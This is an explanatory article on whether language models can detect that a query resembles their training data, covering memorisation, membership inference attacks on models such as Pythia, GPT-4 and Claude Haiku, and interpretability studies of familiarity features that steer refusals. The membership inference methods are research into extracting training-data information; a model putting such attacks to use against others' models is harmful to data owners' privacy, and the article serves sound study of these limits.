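# Whether a language model can tell if a query resembles its training data

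## What it would mean to check a query against training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. Its developer makes it by running a learning procedure over a training corpus, an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. The model answers questions in much the same fluent prose whether the corpus held a thousand discussions of the subject or none. A user who could tell those two situations apart would have a better idea of how far to trust an answer. In standard use, the model can't check a question against its training corpus because it has no access to the corpus.

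### From corpus to weights

Before training, the developer cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). At each position in a text, the formula turns the tokens so far into a probability for every token that could follow. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really did follow, shifts the weights a little so that this token would have come out more probable, and moves on. For a corpus of m documents, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, write the goal as

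$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(x^{(i)};\theta)$$

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th document and θ stands for all the weights. The probability of a document is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it. Nothing in the expression refers to who wrote a document, where it came from, or how many other documents made the same claim.

When somebody types a query, the weights stay fixed. The program feeds the query's tokens through the formula, picks a next token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It never consults the training data. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" and adds that a trained model keeps no access to its training data. That is right about access, but the weights still hold some text, which models can reproduce word for word. According to *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and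 colleagues, 2024), the key replicated finding of research on memorisation is that models are more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it recurs in the training data.

A rough calculation shows that a model's weights have little room for a fuller record. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so anything the weights retained had to be memorised. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the same figure applies at that size (they measured capacity in far smaller models), the weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 or so training tokens. A record of which documents were in the corpus would have to share that space with everything else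 the model learned.

Some language models keep a searchable store of text. *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021) describes the k-nearest-neighbours language model (kNN-LM), which pairs an ordinary model with a collection of text contexts and the token that followed each one. At every step, the system finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and uses the tokens that followed them to help predict the next token. If the collection is the training corpus, the distance to the nearest stored context directly shows whether the corpus held anything like the query. An ordinary model instead blends all its training examples into one set of numbers. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, describes such internal memory as often less transparent than an external store and harder to edit safely.

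The weights don't contain a reliable record of sources either. Khalifa and colleagues describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge and blame standard training for neglecting attribution. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models invented 86% and up to 91.4% of the references they gave without searching. Both groups tried to train an index into the weights by attaching an identifier to each document. Huang and colleagues raised citation precision by as much as 30.2 percentage points over appending a title to each text. But they needed a lot of synthetic training text linking facts to titles, and their program relied on a catalogue outside the weights to restrict citations to titles in the corpus.

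Training raises the probability of texts that are in the corpus, but no step marks a text as missing. A string that never occurred still gets some probability, computed from the same weights as every other string's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also proves that a base model (one trained only to predict the next token) that fits its corpus well must make a certain number of such mistakes. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus occur exactly once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound applies to the total and can't be used to predict which birthdays the model will get wrong.

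The weights do carry traces of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance* (2025) tests whether the probability a model gives to training examples correlates with their order in training. Anyone running that test needs an ordered list of the examples, which the weights do not contain.

### Membership, resemblance, coverage, competence

"Has the model seen this?" can mean at least four different things. Membership is whether a particular text was in the training corpus. Resemblance is how close a query is, in wording or meaning, to something in the corpus. Coverage is how much material the corpus contains on a subject. Competence is whether the model answers that kind of query correctly, regardless of what was in the corpus.

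The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers without having seen that sum in training, so it can answer a query correctly even if the query is not in its training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers a harder case, in which models solved tasks in small invented languages. A search of 8 large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one of the strings, which appeared in one to four places in each corpus that contained it. The paper acknowledges that such checks cannot prove the models had no exposure to the rules, but they make recall an unlikely explanation.

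Membership is also possible with almost no coverage. Suppose a village newsletter in the corpus once printed a councillor's date of birth. The date counts as a member of the training data, but coverage of the councillor is close to nil, and the model will quite possibly get the date wrong. Khalifa and colleagues note that models struggle to produce a fact on request unless training presented it repeatedly, in different wordings or positions.

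Resemblance without membership is what paraphrase produces. The slides for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* list rewording, changes of capitalisation and translation into Chinese as alterations that preserve meaning and slip past a search for matching strings. Such near-copies matter for competence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to test models, and mixed paraphrases of them into the data for a further round of training. Accuracy on those questions rose even when the data contained no exact copy. Anyone checking for the original wording would have called the questions unseen. (The opposite combination, membership without resemblance, is impossible, since a text in the corpus resembles itself.)

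The title of those slides is itself a warning about membership. A model may complete a passage word for word even when string matching does not find that passage in its training corpus, so an exact completion does not establish where the words came from.

Resemblance in wording can also mislead. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines what happens when a sentence pattern associated with one subject area in training appears in another. Performance fell by 0.41 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the pattern was familiar.

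Language models usually do better on topics that their training data covers more, though the strength of this relationship depends on the model. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) compared accuracy on different areas of linguistics with the number of Google hits for each area, a crude proxy for coverage. The correlation was 0.715 for GPT-4o and 0.045 for Llama-3.3-70B.

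### A hypothetical experiment on water use

Suppose a researcher plans a field experiment in which households receive texts about their neighbours' water use on randomly chosen days, and asks a model to predict the result. Studies of social comparison, in which people learn how their behaviour compares with others', are common, but this design is new.

Membership is easy to determine here, and the researcher can do it better than the model can. No report of the experiment exists, so none was in the corpus, though a proposal posted online before training would change the answer. The query probably resembles the training data closely, because the corpus will contain accounts of households learning how much their neighbours use, and the query is like them in most respects. The new part is the phrase "on randomly chosen days", which changes what the experiment measures. It lets the researcher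 compare the same household on days with and without a message, and measure how quickly any effect fades.

Whether the training data covers a query depends on how broadly the subject is described. The corpus holds plenty on social comparison, less on text messages about water, and perhaps nothing on the timing of such messages, and all three are fair descriptions of the subject. We won't know whether the model can predict the result well until somebody runs the experiment, or at least scores the model's predictions for similar experiments whose results could not have been in its training data. The model could confidently forecast, say, a 3% fall in consumption regardless of its coverage or competence.

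### How researchers put numbers on it

The log-probability of a token or text is the logarithm of the probability a model gives it, and a higher value means a less surprising text. If a model gives "use" a probability of 0.9 after "your neighbours' water", the log-probability is about −0.1. For a token with a probability of 0.001, it is about −6.9. Tests of whether a text was in the training data often start from these values, but these tests are weak on ordinary text.

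An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "Neighbours' water use" is a 3-gram if each word counts as one token. Finding a long n-gram in the corpus is much more informative than failing to find it. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a substantial proportion of the n-grams of four or more tokens in its test datasets never occur verbatim in the training corpus of the model it examined.

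Meaning needs a different tool. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together: "texting households their neighbours' water use" and "SMS feedback comparing families' consumption" share no 3-gram but should have nearby embeddings. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, measure how new a text y is by its distance to the closest document d in the corpus C:

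$$\min_{d\in C}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\bigr)$$

Here φ turns a text into its embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so a distance near 0 means a close match. Davydov and colleagues apply this to text that models generate, but the same calculation can measure how closely a query resembles the training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead average similarity over the whole corpus, which estimates how dense the corpus is around the query and is therefore closer to a measure of coverage.

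Researchers often judge any such score by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two real studies score 0.9 and 0.4 for familiarity, and two made-up ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The real study scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Finally, retrieval means fetching documents from an outside source while answering. For example, an assistant might search the web for trials of water-use messages and read the abstracts before it replies. It is then searching the current web, which may include studies that weren't in the training corpus and may no longer include some pages that were.

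### Two positions

*It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input* (Willison, 2023) recounts that in March 2023 somebody asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about its training data, and the reply included Gmail. Google denied this. Such episodes are good evidence against relying on a model's statements about its own training. They are weaker evidence for the view that a model has no way at all to know what it has seen, which also rests on the corpus being unavailable to check against. A signal could exist in a model's probabilities or internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) without showing up in what it states.

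The rival view is that training leaves a usable, graded sense of familiarity, stronger for things the corpus discussed often. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses next-token probabilities as a proxy for exposure during training. It finds that true statements are the most familiar on average, followed by false, fictional and then synthetic ones. This order is sensible and gives the view some support, but the probabilities are not a direct count of what the corpus contained.

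In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of twelve models just before they began to answer, using the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. The classifiers separated real names from invented ones in all four model families. He also compared the familiarity scores with an external measure, each name's Wikipedia page views. For these names, the scores tracked page views in some models but hardly at all in others. The average correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, depending on the model, in the two families adapted to Polish, and never exceeded 0.11 in the other two.

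Judging whether one can answer a query is different from judging whether the query resembles one's training data. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested the first kind of judgement. They asked seven models whether they could answer factual questions correctly, and scored each response by the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The AUROC of this score ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.82. When they then trained new facts into the models, accuracy rose in all seven but the AUROC fell in six. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gained 12 percentage points in accuracy while its AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52. Extra training on the judgement itself reversed the decline, which suggests that the signal is real but does not update automatically when a model learns new facts.

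The two views lead to different predictions for the water experiment. If a model has no access of any kind to its training data, its confidence should carry no information about whether the design is new. If familiarity is graded, the design should register as less familiar than a standard comparison study, but only if the signal responds to the few words about random days as well as to neighbours and water bills. There is some reason to doubt that it would. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models, asked whether a conclusion followed from a premise, could rely on whether the conclusion appeared in their pretraining data instead of on the premise. Similarly, a model trained on many statements that comparison with neighbours lowers consumption could make the same forecast for the new experiment whatever its schedule of messages.

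## Membership tests based on a model's own probabilities

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts in its corpus, so a text's probability can indicate whether the model was trained on it. To test this, a tester runs the text through the model, reduces the token probabilities to one score, and classifies the text as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call this a membership inference attack, a term from privacy research, where the concern is that an outsider could find out whose records were used to train a model. Other approaches use the model's internal activations or ask the model directly.

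Any threshold misses some members and accepts some texts that weren't in the corpus. A lenient threshold catches most members (a high true positive rate) but also accepts many non-members (a high false positive rate). A stricter threshold lowers both rates. The AUROC summarizes the two rates across all possible thresholds.

### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the loss, which is the average surprise per token. For a text x of T tokens it is

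$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and a low value counts as a sign of membership. The trouble is that texts differ enormously in how predictable they are to begin with. A standard copyright notice gets a low loss even from a model that never saw that particular copy, and a strange poem can get a high loss from a model that did train on it.

Min-K% tries to get round this by ignoring the easy tokens. It averages over only the k% of tokens that the model found least likely:

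$$\text{Min-K}(x)=-\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{t\in S_k}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where S_k is the set of those tokens. Take a ten-token sentence in which nine tokens have a log-probability of −0.1 and the last, a rare surname, has −6.9. Its loss is 0.78, and its Min-K% score with k = 10 is 6.9. If training on the sentence had raised the surname's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the loss would have been 0.32 and the Min-K% score 2.3. The nine easy tokens dilute the change in the loss tenfold, but they have no effect on the Min-K% score.

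Another correction is to find out how surprising the text is to other models. With one reference model to hand, the tester can subtract its loss from the target model's loss. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) needs many more. The tester trains a set of reference models with the same design as the target, half of them on data that include the text and half on data that leave it out, and records the loss that each one gives the text. A bell curve fitted to each group gives two distributions, and the score is

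$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{IN}}(L_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{OUT}}(L_\theta(x))}$$

where L_θ(x) is the target model's own loss. A ratio above 1 favours membership. Suppose the models that trained on a text give it an average loss of 2.9, the others give it 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. A target loss of 2.9 then yields a ratio of about 1.65, which is mild evidence. LiRA compares a text only with itself, so it doesn't confuse easy texts with familiar ones.

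### Close to guessing

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five of the tests that need relatively little compute on Pythia, a family of open models, mainly on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits these tests because its training corpus, a public collection called the Pile, has a test portion that the models did not train on. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, physics and mathematics preprints, and computer code.

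Code from GitHub was the only source on which any test had an AUROC above 0.6, and the best result there was about 0.72. On Wikipedia text, with the largest model, the AUROC was 0.516 for the loss, 0.517 for Min-K% and 0.579 for the loss minus a reference model's loss. The models are old, but the experiment still matters because few later experiments have such a clean split between members and non-members.

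Duan and colleagues give two causes. The first is that developers train on enormous corpora and usually go through them only about once, so any single text has little effect on the model. When the researchers tested saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, the AUROC generally rose quickly, then declined as the models saw more data. In another family of models, whose developers repeated the same data several times, the AUROC rose with the number of repetitions.

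The second cause is that non-members share much of their text with the training data, which blurs the distinction between them and members. On average, 41% of the 7-grams in a medical paper from the test portion also occur in the training portion, as do 76.9% of those in code. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUROC of the loss on medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780.

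For a user who cares about resemblance more than membership, that jump looks encouraging, since it suggests that the loss rises as a text gets further from the corpus. But a text made of unusual word sequences may be hard for any model, whatever it trained on. After subtraction of a reference model's loss, the same filtering lifted the AUROC on medical papers only from 0.559 to 0.595. So much of the improvement may reflect how difficult the texts are in general. (The comparison isn't clean, because the reference model probably trained on a lot of the same material.)

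The loss test can also reject lightly reworded training texts more often than new texts. The researchers replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning, and set the loss threshold so that it wrongly accepted 10% of real non-members. The test accepted only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts, quite possibly because the swapped words made the prose less fluent. This makes the loss a worrying choice as a measure of resemblance, since these texts resemble the corpus about as closely as a text can without being in it.

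### A stronger attack

Those results left open whether the signal was missing or the tests were too weak to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale than earlier work. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a corpus of web text. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models.

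LiRA did better than guessing. For models trained with a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size, its AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about 1 billion. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%, so adding more probably wouldn't have changed the results much.

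Repetition made much more difference. The AUROC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset, and 0.744 when the model was trained twice on half the dataset, for the same total number of tokens. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts used late in training were also generally easier to detect than those used early. A low score can therefore mean that the text was never in the corpus, or that it appeared only once, early in training.

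Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, from a pool in which half the texts were members. Of those 1,000 texts, 713 were members. The researchers then tested whether the model would reproduce any of the 713 when given the opening tokens. Even the easiest one to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model's probabilities can therefore help identify a training text that the model will almost never generate.

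It is unclear how far these numbers apply to today's commercial models, which are far larger. Detection improved as models grew when the amount of training data was held constant, but developers usually increase model size and training data together. LiRA also requires training dozens of models similar to the target, some with the text in question and some without, and nobody outside a large developer could do that for a leading model. Users can't be expected to do it for each query.

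### The blind baseline

Some papers report much better results, with AUROCs of 0.8 or 0.9, but most of them use members and non-members from different dates. When a developer keeps its corpus secret, testers can't draw both groups from the same pool, so they usually compare old texts that were presumably in the corpus with texts written after the model's knowledge cutoff. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, does this with Wikipedia pages about events, using members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. Any feature that reveals a text's age will then separate the two groups, even if it has nothing to do with training.

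Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well membership can be predicted without using the model. Their simplest method on WikiMIA extracts the dates in a passage and calls it a member if they all fall before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this method found 52.3% of the members, a classifier based only on which words a passage contained found 94.7%, and the best published attack with access to a model found 43.2%.

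Blind methods beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined, though sometimes by very little. One benchmark compared preprints from February 2023 with preprints from March 2023. GPT-4 came out in the middle of March, and a major computer vision conference had its deadline that month, so the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from that conference's template. The attacks may still extract something from the models, but scores on these benchmarks can't establish that they do.

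Date splits also affect tests for services that return only text. These tests have to estimate familiarity from samples instead of probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give a model the first half of a passage and usually sample 50 continuations. They measure how much of the real second half each continuation covers with matching runs of words, and combine the results, for instance by taking the highest. They treat high coverage as a sign that the passage was in the training data.

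On an updated WikiMIA with non-members from after March 2024, this attack scored 0.84 on GPT-4. Hallinan and colleagues also built a harder benchmark that removes most topic differences by comparing old and recent versions of the same article. On that benchmark, the attack's score on GPT-4 fell to 0.57. The table also shows a similar comparison by Duan and colleagues, who replaced the Pile's held-out Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards.

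| Test and model | AUROC, matched texts | AUROC, texts split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minus reference loss, Pythia 12B (Duan and colleagues) | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-4 (Hallinan and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-4o (Hallinan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Min-K%, LLaMA 65B (Hallinan and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The drop in performance on the harder benchmark may overstate the role of dates. A revised article can share much of its wording with the old version, so some of the benchmark's non-members are near-copies of members, and the boundary between the two is again unclear.

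*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports the highest recent scores for commercial models. Its method, SimMIA, samples only the next word after each successive portion of the real text and gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. It then repeats the sampling with a few known non-members placed before the text and compares the two results. SimMIA reached an AUROC of 0.867 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a variant that counts only exact word matches reached 0.902 on GPT-5-Chat.

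However, the members in that benchmark describe events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members describe events added between March and September 2025. Yi and Li compare SimMIA with ten other attacks, all of which use a model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a simple guess at the date would do. SimMIA's design may make the problem worse, because placing passages from 2025 in front of a text could make other passages from 2025 easier to predict, regardless of what was in the corpus. In a check on the original WikiMIA with Pythia, leaving out the passages placed in front cut the AUROC from 0.701 to 0.574 for the shortest texts. It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from detecting membership.

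### Low surprise without exposure

Even with a perfectly fair benchmark, how well a model predicts a text would not reliably show whether it was trained on that text. Suppose a village newsletter quotes a councillor saying, "At the end of the day, it is our residents who matter most." That sentence may never have appeared in the training data, but a model will assign high probability to nearly every word because the phrases in it appeared there thousands of times. Suppose the newsletter also prints the serial number of the new village lawnmower. If that number appeared once in the training data, the model may still assign low probability to every digit. A test that counts text as training data when its loss is below a threshold would wrongly include the councillor's sentence and miss the serial number.

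The water-use experiment has the same problem. The model could have a low loss on the whole description even though nobody has ever run the study, because a new combination of familiar phrases needn't have a high loss.

A model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on that exact passage. Verbatim completion therefore doesn't prove membership, though it looks like stronger evidence than the model assigning the passage high probability. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 passages, each 50 tokens long, whose second half it completed word for word when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact 50-token matches,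 the new model still completed up to about 40% of the passages.

The researchers then tightened the filter until it removed any stretch of the corpus that shared even a 5-gram with one of the passages. About 1% of the completions survived. For every surviving passage they looked up, the researchers found near-duplicates in the original corpus that the filter in use had missed. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage without similar text in its training data.

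So an exact completion of distinctive text is still decent evidence that the corpus contained something very similar, though not necessarily that exact text. The same team showed how much the training text and the completed text can differ by fine-tuning models on corrupted copies of a new text. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different places each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original text, which it had never seen intact.

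The gap between probability and familiarity also appears in image models. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. One reason is that the house-number pictures vary less and are easier to predict. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect model of the data wouldn't solve the problem, because reversibly changing how images are encoded can change which ones have high probability density. Their argument applies to continuous data, but relabelling discrete tokens does not change their probabilities.

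A related difficulty does carry over to text. Very repetitive text can have a lower loss than nearly everything in a model's training corpus while looking like almost none of it. Something similar happens with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable record of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, but a million such records would almost certainly not include it. A typical record has about 60 heads, even though each such record is far less probable than the all-heads one.

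### What a positive result is worth

How much a test result should change someone's estimate of membership also depends on how likely membership was beforehand. Suppose the water-use researcher discovers that someone once posted a similar proposal on a little-known website, and she puts the chance that it was in the training corpus at 10%. She runs a test that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, the test's AUROC is about 0.64, which is better than most of the results on evenly matched texts.

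Imagine 1,000 proposals in the same position. About 100 of them are members, and the test flags 60 of those. It also flags 360 of the 900 non-members. Only 60 of the 420 flagged proposals were in the corpus:

$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.9}\approx0.14$$

A positive result therefore raises her estimate only from 10% to about 14%, and a negative one lowers it only to about 7%.

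A stronger test would be of limited help. Among the 1,000 highest LiRA scores, members outnumbered non-members by roughly 2.5 to 1, in a pool that was half members. If the starting probability were 10%, a score that high would raise it to about 22%. The SimMIA variant detected 71.7% of members on GPT-5-Chat at a false positive rate of 5%, so a positive result would raise the same 10% to about 61%. That calculation assumes the error rates would be the same for proposals written at the same time as the members. The benchmark gives little reason to assume this, because it compares texts from 2015 and 2016 with texts written in 2025.

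## Recognition signals inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of activations for every token. The final layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Membership tests based on probabilities use only this final result, so their weak performance doesn't rule out a clearer signal in earlier layers. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can check by recording its activations, but users of a commercial chatbot can't because the company keeps the weights.

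### Finding a feature for known names

Activations are hard to interpret because each number tends to contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it computes

$$a(x)=\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx a(x)W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

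JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing x and the count of non-zero entries in a(x). Each entry in a(x) stands for one feature, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction, which it adds to the activations when it is active. Since only a few features are active at once, researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

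Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for features that depend on whether a model can recall facts about a name. They worked mainly with the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. These labels reflect how well the model recalls facts, and nobody checked how often the names occurred in the training corpus.

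Next they recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do:

$$s^{\text{known}}=f^{\text{known}}-f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For an unknown-entity feature, the subtraction is reversed. To avoid picking a feature that only works for, say, basketball players, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature with the highest minimum. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best candidates were in the middle layers.

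The known-entity feature the researchers chose in the smaller model is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". These invented names are worded very much like the real ones, so the features detect something more specific than resemblance. On 283 song titles from after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

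### Steering refusals and inventions

A feature could separate known from unknown names without affecting the answer. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-entity feature turned up, it refused almost all of them, for all four types of name. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and editing the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction reduced them greatly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers turned up the known-entity feature. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B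 showed similar but weaker effects.

The researchers had found these features with a dictionary for the base model. Google added refusals in later training, which apparently used a distinction between known and unknown names that the model already computed.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token's position to another. When Gemma 2 answers a question about a known name, early heads gather the parts of the name onto its last token. Later heads extract the relevant attribute and move it to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and increasing the known-entity feature raised it. So when a name activates the unknown-entity feature,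 the model is more likely to refuse and less likely to retrieve any facts it has about that name.

This evidence is weaker because the push was about twice the normal magnitude of the activations. Brzezinka ran a similar experiment at a range of strengths on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. He used the difference between its average activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" for 42 well-known athletes raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing them the other way for the obscure and invented athletes cut refusals from 73% to zero and raised coherent answers from 27% to 100%. Random directions of the same magnitude never produced a refusal, and at high strength they reduced the output to nonsense. Brzezinka steered the model throughout its answer and tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to derive it. He says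 this shows that the direction can change refusals, but not whether the model normally relies on it.

The other three model families in his study never refused. The largest model in each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented people and places, even though classifiers could separate real from invented names using the same models' activations. A model can therefore have a usable familiarity signal and still answer every question. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of questions about cities, so its refusals reflect caution about biographical questions as well as familiarity.

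### Refusal as the default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names add to the push. If the question contains a familiar name, known-entity features suppress both groups. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name that suppresses neither group. When the researchers turned up the known-entity features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

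This arrangement can fail because a familiar name can be enough to lift the refusal, even if the model doesn't know the fact the user wants. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same request about a less prominent researcher, Josh Batson. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Invented answers are probably common for names like Karpathy's, which appear often enough for the model to recognize them even when it doesn't know the requested fact.

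The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be strong.

Brzezinka's data contain a striking case of recognition without facts. A classifier using the activations of Qwen3-14B separated real Polish names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.859. Yet the model answered correctly only 16% of the time about even the most-viewed tenth of the real names. (Spelling may account for part of the 0.859, since a classifier that used only the letters in each name reached 0.786.)

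The type of question also matters. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about made-up subjects, using 15 relations, so refusal was always the right response. Models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear. A relation is linear if one simple formula works well for turning the activations for any subject into the activations for the matching answer. Such a formula also produces an output for a made-up subject, which may be why the model is less likely to refuse. A user who tests a model with one kind of question about an unfamiliar name could therefore be misled about how it handles other kinds.

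### Small models that answer by default

If refusal is the default in language models generally, a wrong answer should come with some sign that the refusal was suppressed. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for such signs in models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. He uses "confabulation" for a confident wrong answer given instead of a refusal. His 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts from before the knowledge cutoff, and facts from after it. The obscure group is important because many tests confuse facts the model doesn't know with facts that are too recent, and this group separates the two.

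Qwen3-1.7B got 235 questions right, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year. The model never refused a question about obscure older facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. A recent date, rather than missing knowledge alone, seems to trigger refusal in this model.

Kazei then trained classifiers on the activations just before the first word of the answer and compared them with classifiers given only the question, including its wording and subject area. Classifiers using activations were more accurate at telling upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, activations added about 3 points at most, which is within the noise. Without this comparison, high accuracy would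 have been misleading, because much of what looks like a model's self-knowledge can be inferred from the question alone.

A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features gave similar results. Several features that are more active before refusals represent a style of language, such as hedging, apology or official politeness. One of them promotes the word "As", which begins most of this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Kazei found no equivalent for confabulation. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the question's topic or phrasing.

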